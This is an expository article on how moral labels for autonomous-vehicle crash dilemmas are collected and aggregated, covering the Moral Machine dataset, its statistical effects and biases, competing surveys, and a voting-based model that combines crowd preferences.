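# Crowd and expert moral labels for autonomous vehicle dilemmas

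## What a moral label for a driving dilemma is

In research on autonomous vehicles, a moral label is a recorded answer to the question of which outcome a vehicle should choose when every available outcome will harm someone. Researchers need these labels to train software that makes the choice and to test existing software. The labels come from members of the public, hand-written rules, experts and, more recently, language models.

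A driverless car's brakes fail as it nears a pedestrian crossing. If the car stays on course, it will hit a barrier and kill everyone inside: a baby in a stroller, a female athlete, a female doctor and a cat. If it swerves, it will run over five pedestrians who have a green light: another baby, female athlete, female doctor and cat, plus a male athlete. This case is an entry in the data of the Moral Machine, a website that put millions of such choices to volunteers. The respondent, at a desktop computer in the United States, opened the written description and chose to swerve, which saves the four in the car and kills the five on the crossing.

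The codebook in *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023) sets out how this choice looks as data. Each outcome takes up one line of a file with 41 columns, 20 of which count the characters of each type. Turned on its side and cut down to the columns that matter here, the entry reads:

| Column | If the car stays | If the car swerves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention (1 = these characters die if the car swerves) | 0 | 1 |
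| Barrier (1 = the victims are passengers) | 1 | 0 |
| CrossingSignal (0 = no signal involved, 1 = crossing legally, 2 = crossing illegally) | 0 | 1 |
| NumberOfCharacters | 4 | 5 |
| Stroller, FemaleAthlete, FemaleDoctor, Cat | 1 each | 1 each |
| MaleAthlete | 0 | 1 |
| Saved | 1 | 0 |

The last line is the label. Respondents on the website choose an outcome by clicking on the group that dies, so the published "Saved" column reverses the original record. Anyone who misses this reversal will get every label backwards. A shared identifier joins the two lines of the file into a single row of training data, which contains the features of both outcomes and the respondent's choice. Researchers call one respondent's choice between two outcomes a pairwise comparison. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses the term for every brake-failure dilemma on the site.

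Researchers who train models on these rows often condense them further. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) turns a dilemma into a vector (a list of numbers), in which three pedestrians crossing on red appear as a 3 in the "red light" position. *Heuristic-Based Weak Learning for Automated Decision-Making* (Steed and Williams, 2020) replaces the full list of characters with 17 counts, such as how many female, old, medical or law-abiding characters a choice would save.

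In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) presented every character's identity and every death as certain. They concede that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project tractable. A real car would have only probabilities for who is in front of it and who would survive.

### Why the choice comes before the crash

In 2014 a truck driver lost his brakes on a hill in Ithaca, New York, and had to choose between hitting a group of construction workers and hitting a café. He chose the café, and a bartender died (Scientific American, *Survey Polls the World*). People judge such a driver leniently because he had no time to think. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) argues that programmers and manufacturers lack this excuse. Because they write the car's response without urgent time pressure,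 he says, they owe a better decision than a startled human could make. In an interview carried by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Lin calls writing the response in advance "pre-scripting the accident".

Lin thinks a car cannot always avoid the choice by braking or handing control back to a person. Hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with a truck close behind, and a passenger who has been reading or napping cannot take over in the second or two that a typical accident allows. The programmer cannot leave the choice out either. Software that picks a path generally uses a cost function, which assigns an expected cost to each option and selects the one with the lowest cost, so someone has to decide what cost to assign to hitting one thing rather than another. Lin argues that people have to stipulate these values because no measurement will supply them.

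Suryana and Rahmani (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, argue that extreme scenarios such as crash dilemmas rarely apply to real vehicle decisions. They have in mind milder, everyday conflicts, in which a human driver will bend a traffic rule for safety or efficiency but an autonomous vehicle tends to stick to it. Awad and colleagues admit that the frequency of true dilemmas is extremely hard to estimate, but argue that it doesn't matter, since people must agree on an answer beforehand whether the cases are rare or extremely rare. Both views can be right. Crash dilemmas need an answer even if they are rare, but their rarity means that labels for them cover only a small part of what it takes for a car to behave well.

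Rarity is also one reason researchers work with invented cases. A learning system needs many examples, and LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, notes that crashes are too uncommon in driving data to provide them. Someone has to invent the examples and ask what the car should do.

The made-up cases are modeled on the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In her version, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where it will kill five workmen or steer onto another where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the problem its name, added variants. In one that philosophers often discuss, the only way to save the five is to push a bystander off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The problem is to explain why steering seems permissible to many people and pushing does not, even though both actions kill one person to save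 five.

Foot was writing about abortion, and she used trams partly because readers have fewer settled opinions about them. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) applied the case to machines in *Why Machine Ethics?*, before driverless cars were a popular topic. They asked how an automated train should steer if there were five railway workers on one track and a child on the other.

LaCroix regards much of the later borrowing as a mistake. He holds that a moral dilemma is designed to have no right answer. Philosophers vary its details to find out which ones change people's intuitions, then look for a theory that explains the changes. But a set of labels is an answer key, so a researcher has to say what makes its answers correct before using it.

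### Three meanings of "ground truth"

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labels that researchers use to train or score a model, which they treat as correct whether or not they are. This causes little trouble with photographs of cats and dogs, but "correct" can mean at least three things when the label is for a driving dilemma.

"Ground truth" can mean what respondents will answer, as when Steed and Williams call the recorded choices of Moral Machine visitors "ground-truth". Such a label states a fact about people, so the swerve label above is correct as long as that one American really clicked on it. When answers conflict, the researcher must also say whose answer counts. *A Voting-Based System* aims at the collective choice of 1.3 million respondents, each of whom saw only a handful of dilemmas, and acknowledges that nobody knows what that choice would be.

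Ground truth can also mean what the public will accept. This standard matters most to Awad and colleagues, who argue that a solution all ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. Survey answers are evidence about acceptance, but the two can differ. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, suppose that a car facing five pedestrians really ought to swerve into a barrier and kill its passenger. Buyers might still prefer a car that always protects the passenger, and manufacturers would have a commercial reason to build it. Awad and colleagues also expect that preferences could change once cars have made such choices and the victims are identifiable people.

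Finally, ground truth can mean what is morally right, but philosophers dispute whether there is anything for such a label to match. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, independent of what anyone thinks. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false because there are no objective values for them to describe. Non-cognitivists hold that moral claims express attitudes and so are neither true nor false. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that anyone who scores how ethical a model is against a set of labels tacitly sides with the realists, and also assumes that people can find out what the moral facts are.

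LaCroix considers the anti-realist reply that if there are no moral facts, social acceptability is the closest thing available, and survey data are the right tool for measuring it. He grants this, but objects to researchers who measure a sociological fact and then present it as a moral one. Crowd answers can therefore still be used as labels, provided that researchers treat them as measures of social acceptability both when collecting them and when reporting the result.

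One of Lin's cases shows how much the meanings of a label can differ. A car must swerve left and kill an eight-year-old girl, or swerve right and kill an 80-year-old grandmother. If it does neither, both die. Suppose most respondents would spare the girl, so a researcher records "spare the girl" as the label. The label is a correct forecast of what people will answer. The public would probably also accept a car that followed it, since Awad and colleagues think a strong backlash is inevitable the day a car sacrifices children.

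The same label is disputed as a claim about what is right. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that vehicles must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Lin adds that the engineers' association IEEE commits its members not to discriminate by age, and that doing so in a crash seems wrong in the same way as discriminating by race or religion. A car trained on the label would match public opinion but break the commission's rule. These objections do not prove the respondents wrong. Lin accepts that there are reasons to spare the girl, who has most of her life ahead of her, and that the grandmother might insist on it. He doubts only that such reasons are enough to justify discrimination.

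### Where labels come from and how machines use them

A crowd label is one lay respondent's answer or many respondents' answers combined. A heuristic is a simple rule, such as "save more lives", that picks an outcome in the dilemmas where it applies. Researchers can write several heuristics as code and train a model on their combined labels, a method known as weak supervision. An expert label comes from people with relevant knowledge, such as moral philosophers, vehicle engineers or members of an ethics commission. Researchers can also get a label from a language model by describing both outcomes in text and prompting it to pick one.

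In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), academic philosophers relabelled part of ETHICS, a collection of moral questions labelled by crowdworkers. They called their own labels more "expert" (their quotation marks) because of their professional training. Whether such training improves moral judgement is disputed.

The wording of a prompt to a language model determines which kind of ground truth a label could provide. The prompt in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes two brake-failure outcomes and asks for a one-word verdict on which is better for autonomous driving. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate human behaviour, tells the model that it is a user of the Moral Machine website, which makes the answer a forecast of what people would click. A model could give different answers to the two prompts without contradicting itself.

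Labels matter most in bottom-up approaches to building moral choices into a machine. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, distinguishes these from top-down approaches. In a top-down design, an ethical theory or a set of rules, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule, controls how the system evaluates every action. In a bottom-up design, the system starts without such a theory and acquires its standards by learning, development or simulated evolution.

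Later authors use "bottom-up" more narrowly, for models that learn from human judgements. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million annotations of everyday moral situations. A model trained on Moral Machine choices is bottom-up in the same sense. Steed and Williams describe the trade-off between writing rules and learning from people's answers. People affected by a system can read its rules, but the designers who write them gain influence. A model that learns from answers handles new situations better, but collecting the data costs more and the model absorbs any biases in those answers.

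Many systems mix the two. In GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, ethicists compare pairs of actions in particular cases, and the program infers general principles from their verdicts. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) presents it as the expert counterpart to the crowdsourced Moral Machine. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) classifies GenEth as a hybrid, while Steed and Williams list it as top-down. Heuristic labels are just as hard to classify, because people write the rules and a model then learns from the labels those rules produce.

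The usual score for both models and heuristics is the agreement rate, which is the share of respondents' pairwise comparisons that the model or heuristic predicts correctly. In the dilemma at the start of this section, the rules "save more lives" and "do not hit pedestrians who are crossing legally" both predict staying on course. The respondent chose to swerve, so both predictions count as wrong.

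The score measures only whether verdicts match. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) separates label agreement, where a person and a model reach the same judgement, from agreement in their reasons for it. The American respondent may have believed that a car should protect its passengers first, or may have misread the picture, and the file does not record which. Disagreement among respondents also limits the maximum score. When two people give opposite answers to the same dilemma, a model that gives one answer per dilemma can match only one of them.

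## How crowd labels are collected

The largest collection of crowd labels for driving dilemmas comes from the Moral Machine, a site that Awad and colleagues opened to the public in June 2016. Visitors answer one question, "What should the self-driving car do?", by choosing one of two answers. When other researchers changed the sample, the wording, the pictures or the list of answers, the majority view sometimes changed.

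### A session on the Moral Machine

A session has 13 brake-failure dilemmas, each shown as two pictures, one for staying on course and one for swerving. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares the other. Visitors must pick one outcome and can't answer that the two are equally bad, or that the car should ignore who the people are. They see only the pictures unless they click a button to read a description.

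There are 20 types of character. Eighteen are human: a man, a woman, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a boy, a girl, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a large man, a large woman, a homeless person, a criminal, and a male and a female athlete, executive and doctor. The other two are a dog and a cat.

The site varies nine factors. Six describe the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. A session contains two dilemmas on each of these six, plus one that mixes characters at random. The other three vary in every dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the car must choose between passengers and pedestrians or between two groups of pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or with no signal.

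To build an age dilemma, for example, the software picks a number from one to five and draws that many pairs of characters. The two characters in a pair have the same gender but different ages, so a boy may be paired with a man or an elderly man, and a man with an elderly man. Female characters are paired the same way. The younger member of each pair joins one group and the older member joins the other. The "young" group in the data is therefore sometimes made up of adults facing elderly people, and in those rows "spare the young" is not a label about children.

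With six possible pairs and up to five draws, there are 461 distinct age dilemmas. The same method gives 461 for fitness, 791 for gender, 58,547 for social status, 193,038 for species and 1,168,629 for number, or 1,421,927 in all. The three remaining factors can combine in 18 ways, which brings the total to 25,594,686, the "26 million" dilemmas that Awad and colleagues mention. This total excludes the random dilemmas.

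These counts determine how many answers each dilemma receives. Every session draws two dilemmas from each of the six groups, so each group has received about 6 million of the site's 39.61 million answers. Dilemmas in the age group have received several hundred answers each on average. The number group has about 21 million possible dilemmas, so most of them have no answers. Researchers have to infer the crowd's labels for those from answers to other dilemmas, usually with a fitted model.

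After the thirteenth dilemma, visitors see a summary of their own choices, such as which character they spared most often, next to the average of other users. They can also fill in a survey about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues analysed the surveys of 492,921 users.

### From clicks to average effects

The 39.61 million decisions came from 233 countries and territories. According to Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, about 2.3 million people made them. To summarise the answers, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method that varies several attributes at once and estimates the effect of each one separately. The result for each attribute is its average marginal component effect, or AMCE: how much the attribute changes the probability that respondents spare a group, averaged over all the other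 attributes. For age, the formula is

AMCE = Σ P(c) × [S(younger, c) − S(older, c)]

Here *c* is one combination of the other attributes, such as "pedestrians, crossing legally, who will die if the car swerves". S(younger, *c*) is the share of younger groups in that situation that respondents spared, and S(older, *c*) is the same share for older groups. The formula multiplies the difference between the two shares in each situation by that situation's weight, P(*c*), and adds up the results. The weights matter because the site shows dilemmas without a crossing signal more often than dilemmas with one, so an uncorrected effect of age would mostly describe crossings with no signal.

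The AMCE for age is 0.49. In an age dilemma, a younger group always faces an older one and exactly one of them survives, so the rates at which respondents spare each group must add up to about 1. A difference of 0.49 means respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The AMCE doesn't measure how many people hold the preference, because it would be the same if everyone spared the younger group three times in four or if three-quarters of respondents always did and the rest never did.

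Paulo and colleagues list all nine effects. The last column below applies the arithmetic from the age example to each of them.

| Respondents tended to spare | AMCE | Approximate share of dilemmas in which they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| People crossing legally over people crossing illegally | 0.35 | 67.5% |
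| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Whoever survives if the car stays on course | 0.06 | 53% |

The social status row compares only executives with homeless people. Awad and colleagues left doctors, pregnant women and criminals out of that calculation to make its meaning clearer.

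They also estimated how likely respondents were to spare each character when it stood alone, compared with an ordinary adult. The probability of being spared was 0.15 higher for a girl than for an adult, and 0.16 lower for a cat. Respondents spared dogs more often than criminals.

The sizes of these effects depend on how the site pairs its characters. When the main data were collected, men always faced women and humans always faced pets. Awad and colleagues later added a few dilemmas in which similar groups face each other, such as men against men, but left them out of the results. They expect that giving such dilemmas equal weight would roughly halve the effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the other three. The effect of age would then be about 0.25 and that of species about 0.29, both smaller than the effect of crossing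 legally. They argue that this weighting would make the comparison between the nine factors unfair. Still, their well-known ranking, with humans, numbers and youth as the top three, applies to dilemmas in which the groups always differ in the attribute being tested.

Respondents' own characteristics had little effect on their preferences. Awad and colleagues examined six, and found that none changed any preference by as much as 0.1 or reversed it. For example, men and women both tended to spare women, though the tendency was stronger among women.

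Countries differed more. "The Moral Machine Experiment" put each country's nine effects on a common scale for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. Grouping the countries with the most similar profiles produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with a history of French rule. The preference for the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, which also has a weaker preference for humans over pets. All three clusters favour pedestrians over passengers, and lawful over unlawful pedestrians, to about the same degree.

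Some of these differences correlate with conditions in each country. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people crossing illegally. Respondents from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between rich and poor characters. A worldwide label for a dilemma decided by one of these attributes therefore depends on how many visitors came from each country.

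### Who answered

The respondents selected themselves by visiting a website that had gone viral. About 70% were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college.

Awad and colleagues tested how much this mattered by post-stratification, which reweights a sample to match the make-up of the population. They did this only for Americans who had filled in the survey, using 15 million US Census Bureau records for comparison. They sorted both groups into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education. Respondents fell into 280 of the cells, and the other 20 contained less than 4% of the census records. They then weighted each answer by its cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If older women with a certain income and education made up 2% of the population but only 0.5% of respondents, each of their answers would count four times.

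The reweighting barely changed the larger effects and did not change their order, but the small preference for pedestrians over passengers was not stable.

The authors concede that this check cannot establish how a representative sample would have answered. It assumes that people who visited the site think like people of the same age, gender, income and education who didn't, which they call a strong assumption. People interested in driverless cars might be both more likely to visit and more likely to answer in a particular way, and census data can't correct for that. They would also have to repeat the check in 129 other countries. They conclude that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer, though they think the sample resembles the tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt the cars first.

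The United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied a disproportionate share of the visitors. Weighting all countries equally would make Luxembourg count as much as a very populous country, while weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues consider both options, as well as leaving the data as they are, justifiable but open to criticism.

The researchers also defend their sample by pointing out that its answers fit what was already known about differences between countries. Across 72 countries, those that differed more from the United States culturally, as measured by the World Values Survey, also tended to differ more from it in their moral preferences, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that people weren't clicking at random, but it doesn't show that the young men who answered in each country represent everyone else there.

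Other checks concerned the website itself. The effects were similar for the first and last dilemmas in a session, for outcomes on the left and right of the screen, and for phones and desktop computers. They were larger among people who had read the written descriptions. Awad and colleagues take this to mean that unclear pictures made the published effects too small. But visitors chose whether to read the descriptions, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

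### Passengers or pedestrians

Other surveys have produced much stronger preferences between passengers and pedestrians than the Moral Machine did, and in both directions.

Before the site opened, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six surveys on Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay (*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, 2015). Their 1,928 participants lived in the United States and received 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% of the 182 participants said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved of it.

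In their fourth survey, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 267 people to divide 100 points among several algorithms three times, based on how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points on each of the first two questions but only 33 on the third. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in some cases a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy different cars. The median rating was 19 out of 100 for a car that would sacrifice them both to minimise deaths and 50 for a car that put its passengers first.

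Regulation was also unpopular. In the fifth survey, of 376 people, average support for legally requiring such sacrifices stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, 393 people rated how likely they were to buy each type of car, and the median was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths. Someone collecting labels from the same respondents could record "sacrifice the passenger" from the moral question and "protect the passenger" from the purchase question.

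In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues had a better sample. Their 1,317 respondents came from a standing panel run by the University of Gothenburg and were fairly representative of Sweden's population. In their scenario, a huge rock falls in front of a self-driving car. If the car continues, it hits the rock and its passengers die. If it swerves, it kills the pedestrians on a crossing in the other lane. Each respondent saw ten combinations of one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians and said how the car should be programmed for each. The researchers asked them to judge as impartial spectators, without imagining themselves in the scene.

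Habla and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the dilemma. In the control version, everyone was an adult and nobody had broken a rule. In the second, the pedestrians were crossing on red, and in the third, they were ten-year-old children. Respondents made 12,815 decisions in all. They sacrificed the passengers in 78% of decisions in the control version, 61% when the pedestrians were jaywalking and 89% when the pedestrians were children.

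The Swedish respondents appear far more willing than the Americans to spare pedestrians, but swerving killed the passenger in the American dilemmas and the pedestrians in the Swedish ones. With one person on each side, the typical answer in both surveys was to stay on course. Habla and colleagues suggest that an aversion to swerving may explain part of their result. The Moral Machine can separate this aversion from preferences about whom to spare because it randomly varies which group dies if the car swerves, and it found a preference for staying on course of only 0.06. If that figure holds elsewhere, dislike of swerving explains little of the gap, and the rest must come from the samples, the scenarios or the questions.

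The Swedish data also show that a summary can hide how individuals decide. Only 24% of respondents in the control version saved the larger group every time they could, although about two-thirds of decisions between groups of different sizes saved the larger one. More than half (53%) sacrificed the passengers in all ten cases, whatever the numbers, and often saved the larger group simply because it was the pedestrians. A researcher who saw only the two-thirds figure might wrongly conclude that most people follow the rule "save more lives".

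Habla and colleagues fitted a statistical model to find the trade-off that would explain the choices. In the control version, the average respondent gave one more pedestrian the same weight as one more passenger, but needed a large benefit before letting the car hit any pedestrian. With one pedestrian on the road, this respondent would let the car swerve only if it held about four passengers. The threshold fell to about two when the pedestrian was jaywalking and rose to about six when the pedestrian was a child.

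### An option to treat people equally

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray suspected some of the Moral Machine's results came from forcing people to choose. In 2020 they published surveys in which respondents could also say the car should treat both groups equally. Paulo and colleagues describe two of these surveys, the first with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and the second with 843 Americans.

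| | Two options only | Equality option, first survey | Equality option, second survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young or old | 96.1% save the young | 22.2% save the young, 77.3% treat equally | 38.8% save the young, 61.1% treat equally |
| More or fewer lives | 99.6% save more | 60.0% save more, 39.7% treat equally | 81.6% save more, 17.9% treat equally |

Even with two options, Bigman and Gray's respondents gave more lopsided answers than the Moral Machine's, who spared the younger group about 75% of the time. Bigman and Gray asked for a general policy, whereas Moral Machine visitors judged particular cases in which other factors, such as a red light, could count against the younger group.

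The two surveys with an equality option got different results because they worded it differently. In the first, it was the only option that didn't mention killing, so Paulo and colleagues suspect that some people took it to mean nobody would die. Bigman and Gray corrected the wording in the second survey. Support for equality fell, but a majority still chose it when asked about age.

The Moral Machine team replied with data not used in their main paper. After a session, visitors could correct the site's summary of their preferences by moving a slider for each factor, such as one between "young" and "old". The team argued that the middle of the slider works like an equality option. More than 99% of the 585,531 people who were offered the sliders moved at least one. The strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for the law-abiding stayed strong, but people moved the slider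 to the middle for some weaker preferences, such as the preference for women over men.

Paulo and colleagues are not fully convinced, because someone who has just made 13 choices may not want to contradict them. They also point out that "treat equally" could mean either that the car should ignore personal features and follow some other rule, such as staying in its lane, or that it should choose at random. Choosing at random would kill the larger group about half the time, and almost nobody in Bigman and Gray's surveys wanted to save fewer people.

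Both sides agree that many people want to save more lives even when they have another option, so that label looks fairly reliable. The label "spare the young" looks less reliable, because a large majority choose it when they have to pick, but when people can decline to discriminate, more of them do that than choose to spare the young.

In November 2021, 406 people recruited through the survey site Prolific answered eight dilemmas in which a car could stay on course and endanger pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers. They could also answer "no preference". Respondents chose to swerve in 62.5% of cases, to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. A forced choice would have recorded that last group of answers as preferences for one side or the other. Respondents were more likely to swerve when there were more pedestrians than passengers or when the car had a red light.

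About half of these respondents had unlimited time, while the others had 15 seconds per dilemma, roughly the average time people needed in a pretest. Time pressure made swerving more likely. Labels collected under time pressure may therefore reflect people's reflexes, which is a problem if the reason for deciding in advance is that programmers have time to think.

### Pictures, viewpoints and laws

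The Moral Machine shows its characters as simple icons seen from outside. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, tested whether more lifelike pictures change people's moral priorities. They showed black-and-white schematic drawings to 103 people and 3D animations of the same traffic scenes to another 101, nearly all of them students. Participants rated how relevant ten considerations were to the car's decision, on a scale from 1 to 5, rather than choosing who should die. The considerations included physical harm, vulnerability, legality and damage to the car. Each type of scene had a critical version, in which harm was likely, and a non-critical version.

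In the non-critical scenes, people who watched the animations gave less weight to damage to the car than people who saw the drawings (about 3.1 versus 3.81) and slightly more to physical harm (3.77 versus 3.58). In the critical scenes, they gave more weight to a pedestrian's responsibility for causing the danger (3.55 versus 3.12). Gros and colleagues conclude that animations lead people to think in a more utilitarian way, with more concern for reducing overall harm.

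That reading is debatable. In the critical scenes, people rated damage to the car higher with animations than with drawings (2.34 against 2.01), although this difference was not among those reported as significant. People who saw animations also gave more weight to social status, which is hard to describe as concern about harm. The two groups took part about a year apart, and the animations differed from the drawings in colour, depth and background as well as movement, so the study can't isolate a cause. The results also suggest a practical problem, which is that animation can make a harmless scene look dangerous. Half the judgements of non-critical animated scenes correctly called them non-critical, compared with 60% for the drawings.

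The viewpoint from which people see a dilemma can also affect their judgements. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies, the first in virtual reality with 184 people. Each participant watched the dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer, saw both possible actions play out until just before the collision, and then chose the more acceptable one. Across the two studies, people who watched as pedestrians preferred the car to endanger its occupants instead of them. They showed no such self-interest when the alternative was endangering other pedestrians. The effect was stronger when a human was driving. Viewpoint made no significant difference in the Prolific survey, which used still pictures, so the effect may depend on how immersed people are.

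Kallioinen and colleagues also found that people judged human drivers and self-driving cars largely alike, but more strongly wanted the self-driving car to minimise harm. Judgements of human drivers therefore only approximate the labels people would give for autonomous vehicles.

People's beliefs about the law also influence their moral labels. *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, by the legal scholar Bert Huang, describes a driverless car that swerves to avoid a falling tree and heads for two cyclists. It can either seriously injure both of them or swerve again into a ditch and seriously injure its passenger. It swerves into the ditch. Huang told some of his 952 American respondents that the law requires cars to put their passengers first, others that it requires cars to minimise casualties, and the rest that the law does not address the matter. He then asked whether swerving into the ditch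 was morally prohibited, permissible or required.

| What respondents heard about the law | Prohibited | Permissible | Required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars must put passengers first | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| Cars must minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| The law has nothing to say | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

The accident and the car's decision were the same for everyone. Changing the law from passengers first to fewest casualties raised the share who thought the sacrifice was morally required from 31% to 45% (p < 0.001). But even among people who were told that the car had broken the law by sacrificing its passenger, about twice as many called the sacrifice required as called it prohibited.

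Huang describes a possible feedback loop in which a new law shifts people's moral intuitions in its favour, and a later survey then appears to show public support for it. He adds that survey respondents may already have the laws for human drivers in mind. This could partly explain why Moral Machine visitors preferred to spare people crossing legally, since they knew that jaywalking is illegal in many places. Researchers can't remove such beliefs from crowd labels, but they could ask respondents what they think the law is and record the answer next to each label.

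### Whether people repeat their answers

Using a single click as a label assumes that the respondent would click the same way again. Researchers can't test this directly with Moral Machine data, because there are 26 million possible dilemmas and a visitor is extremely unlikely to see the same one twice. The closest evidence is that the average effects stay nearly constant from the first dilemma of a session to the thirteenth, which rules out a large general drift as people tire or learn. Individuals could still be changing their minds in opposite directions, since those changes would cancel out in the average.

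More than 99% of people moved at least one of the nine sliders, but this doesn't show that nearly everyone disagreed with their own answers. Moving one slider is a small correction, and the summary being corrected is rough. Each session contains only two dilemmas designed to test gender, two for age and so on, and other factors vary at the same time. Someone who spared the women in both gender dilemmas because the men were crossing on red would see a preference for women in the summary, and could reject it without changing their mind about either case.

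Asking people the same question twice is difficult because they remember their first answer. To avoid this problem, Kallioinen and colleagues showed each participant the dilemmas from only one viewpoint. If participants had seen the same scene as a passenger and then as a pedestrian, the researchers could not have told whether people were responding to the new viewpoint or trying to be consistent with their earlier answer. A fair test of stability would need enough time or enough other questions between the two attempts for people to forget their first answer.

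Researchers can collect more than the choice itself. Kallioinen and colleagues had participants rate their confidence in each judgement from 0 to 100, and treated high scores as a sign of more robust judgements. The Moral Machine records choices as a 1 or a 0 in the "Saved" column, whether the participant was confident or chose at random.

### Asking about risk instead of certain death

The dilemmas so far all tell respondents what each action will lead to, whereas a real car's actions only make outcomes more or less likely. A car that moves a little to the left to give a cyclist more room slightly raises the risk to anyone on that side, even though nobody gets hurt on almost every trip.

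In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked German respondents to position a self-driving car between two other road users by sliding it left or right through 99 positions. The chance of a collision was very small, but it rose ever more steeply as the car moved from the middle towards either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved. Each person judged one of 29 situations, which differed in how many people were in the other cars, whether a cyclist replaced the car on the right, and whether respondents were to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car.

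People left the self-driving car in the middle when there was one person on each side, as they would if they cared only about avoiding accidents. When one of the other cars held more people, they moved the self-driving car towards the one with fewer, accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash in return for a less deadly one. The shift was modest. When the self-driving car was empty, they moved it by about two of the 99 positions for each one-point increase in the ratio of passengers between the two other cars. They gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one occupant. Cyclists' physical vulnerability can't easily explain this, since every collision was fatal to everyone involved.

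Respondents who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car positioned it much as outside observers did. They were willing to accept a slightly higher risk to protect a larger number of strangers. Krügel and Uhl contrast this with earlier American surveys, in which people praised self-sacrificing cars but didn't want to buy one, and suggest that people are more altruistic when they face a risk instead of certain death. The comparison isn't exact, because the American surveys asked what people would buy, while the German one asked where the car should drive.

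The format is also harder for respondents. Krügel and Uhl started with a representative sample of 4,104 people, but only the 1,807 who correctly answered two comprehension questions could take part. Those who remained may no longer be representative. Their answers would also need different handling as training data, since each is a position on a scale rather than a choice between two outcomes.

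## Combining conflicting crowd answers into one decision

The simplest way to turn conflicting answers into a label is to take a vote on each dilemma. Voting can't label most of the Moral Machine's possible dilemmas, because no one has answered them.

In real traffic, a feature such as a passenger's age can take any value, so a car would almost certainly face a case that nobody had judged. Researchers therefore fit a model to people's answers and use it to predict what those people would choose in new cases.

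### A set of weights for each voter

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built a system from 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, or about 14 per person. The system collects comparisons, fits a model of each voter, averages the models into one, and uses that average to choose an outcome when a dilemma arises. The authors intend the last step only for cases where there is no technical solution and the law doesn't settle the matter.

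Each outcome has 23 features. One records whether the people are passengers or pedestrians, one records whether they are crossing legally, 20 each count the characters of one type, and the last is the total number of characters.

Each voter has a weight for every feature. Multiplying the features of an outcome by the voter's weights and adding up the results gives the outcome's score. The voter usually chooses the outcome with the higher score, but not always, because the model adds a random error to each score. Models of this kind are called random utility models. This one, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, uses normally distributed errors, which leads to a simple formula:

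P(voter chooses x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here β is the voter's list of weights, x and z are the features of the two outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the scores are equal, the voter is equally likely to choose either outcome. A gap of 1 raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring outcome to 84%, and a gap of 2 raises it to about 98%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the voter's answers most probable.

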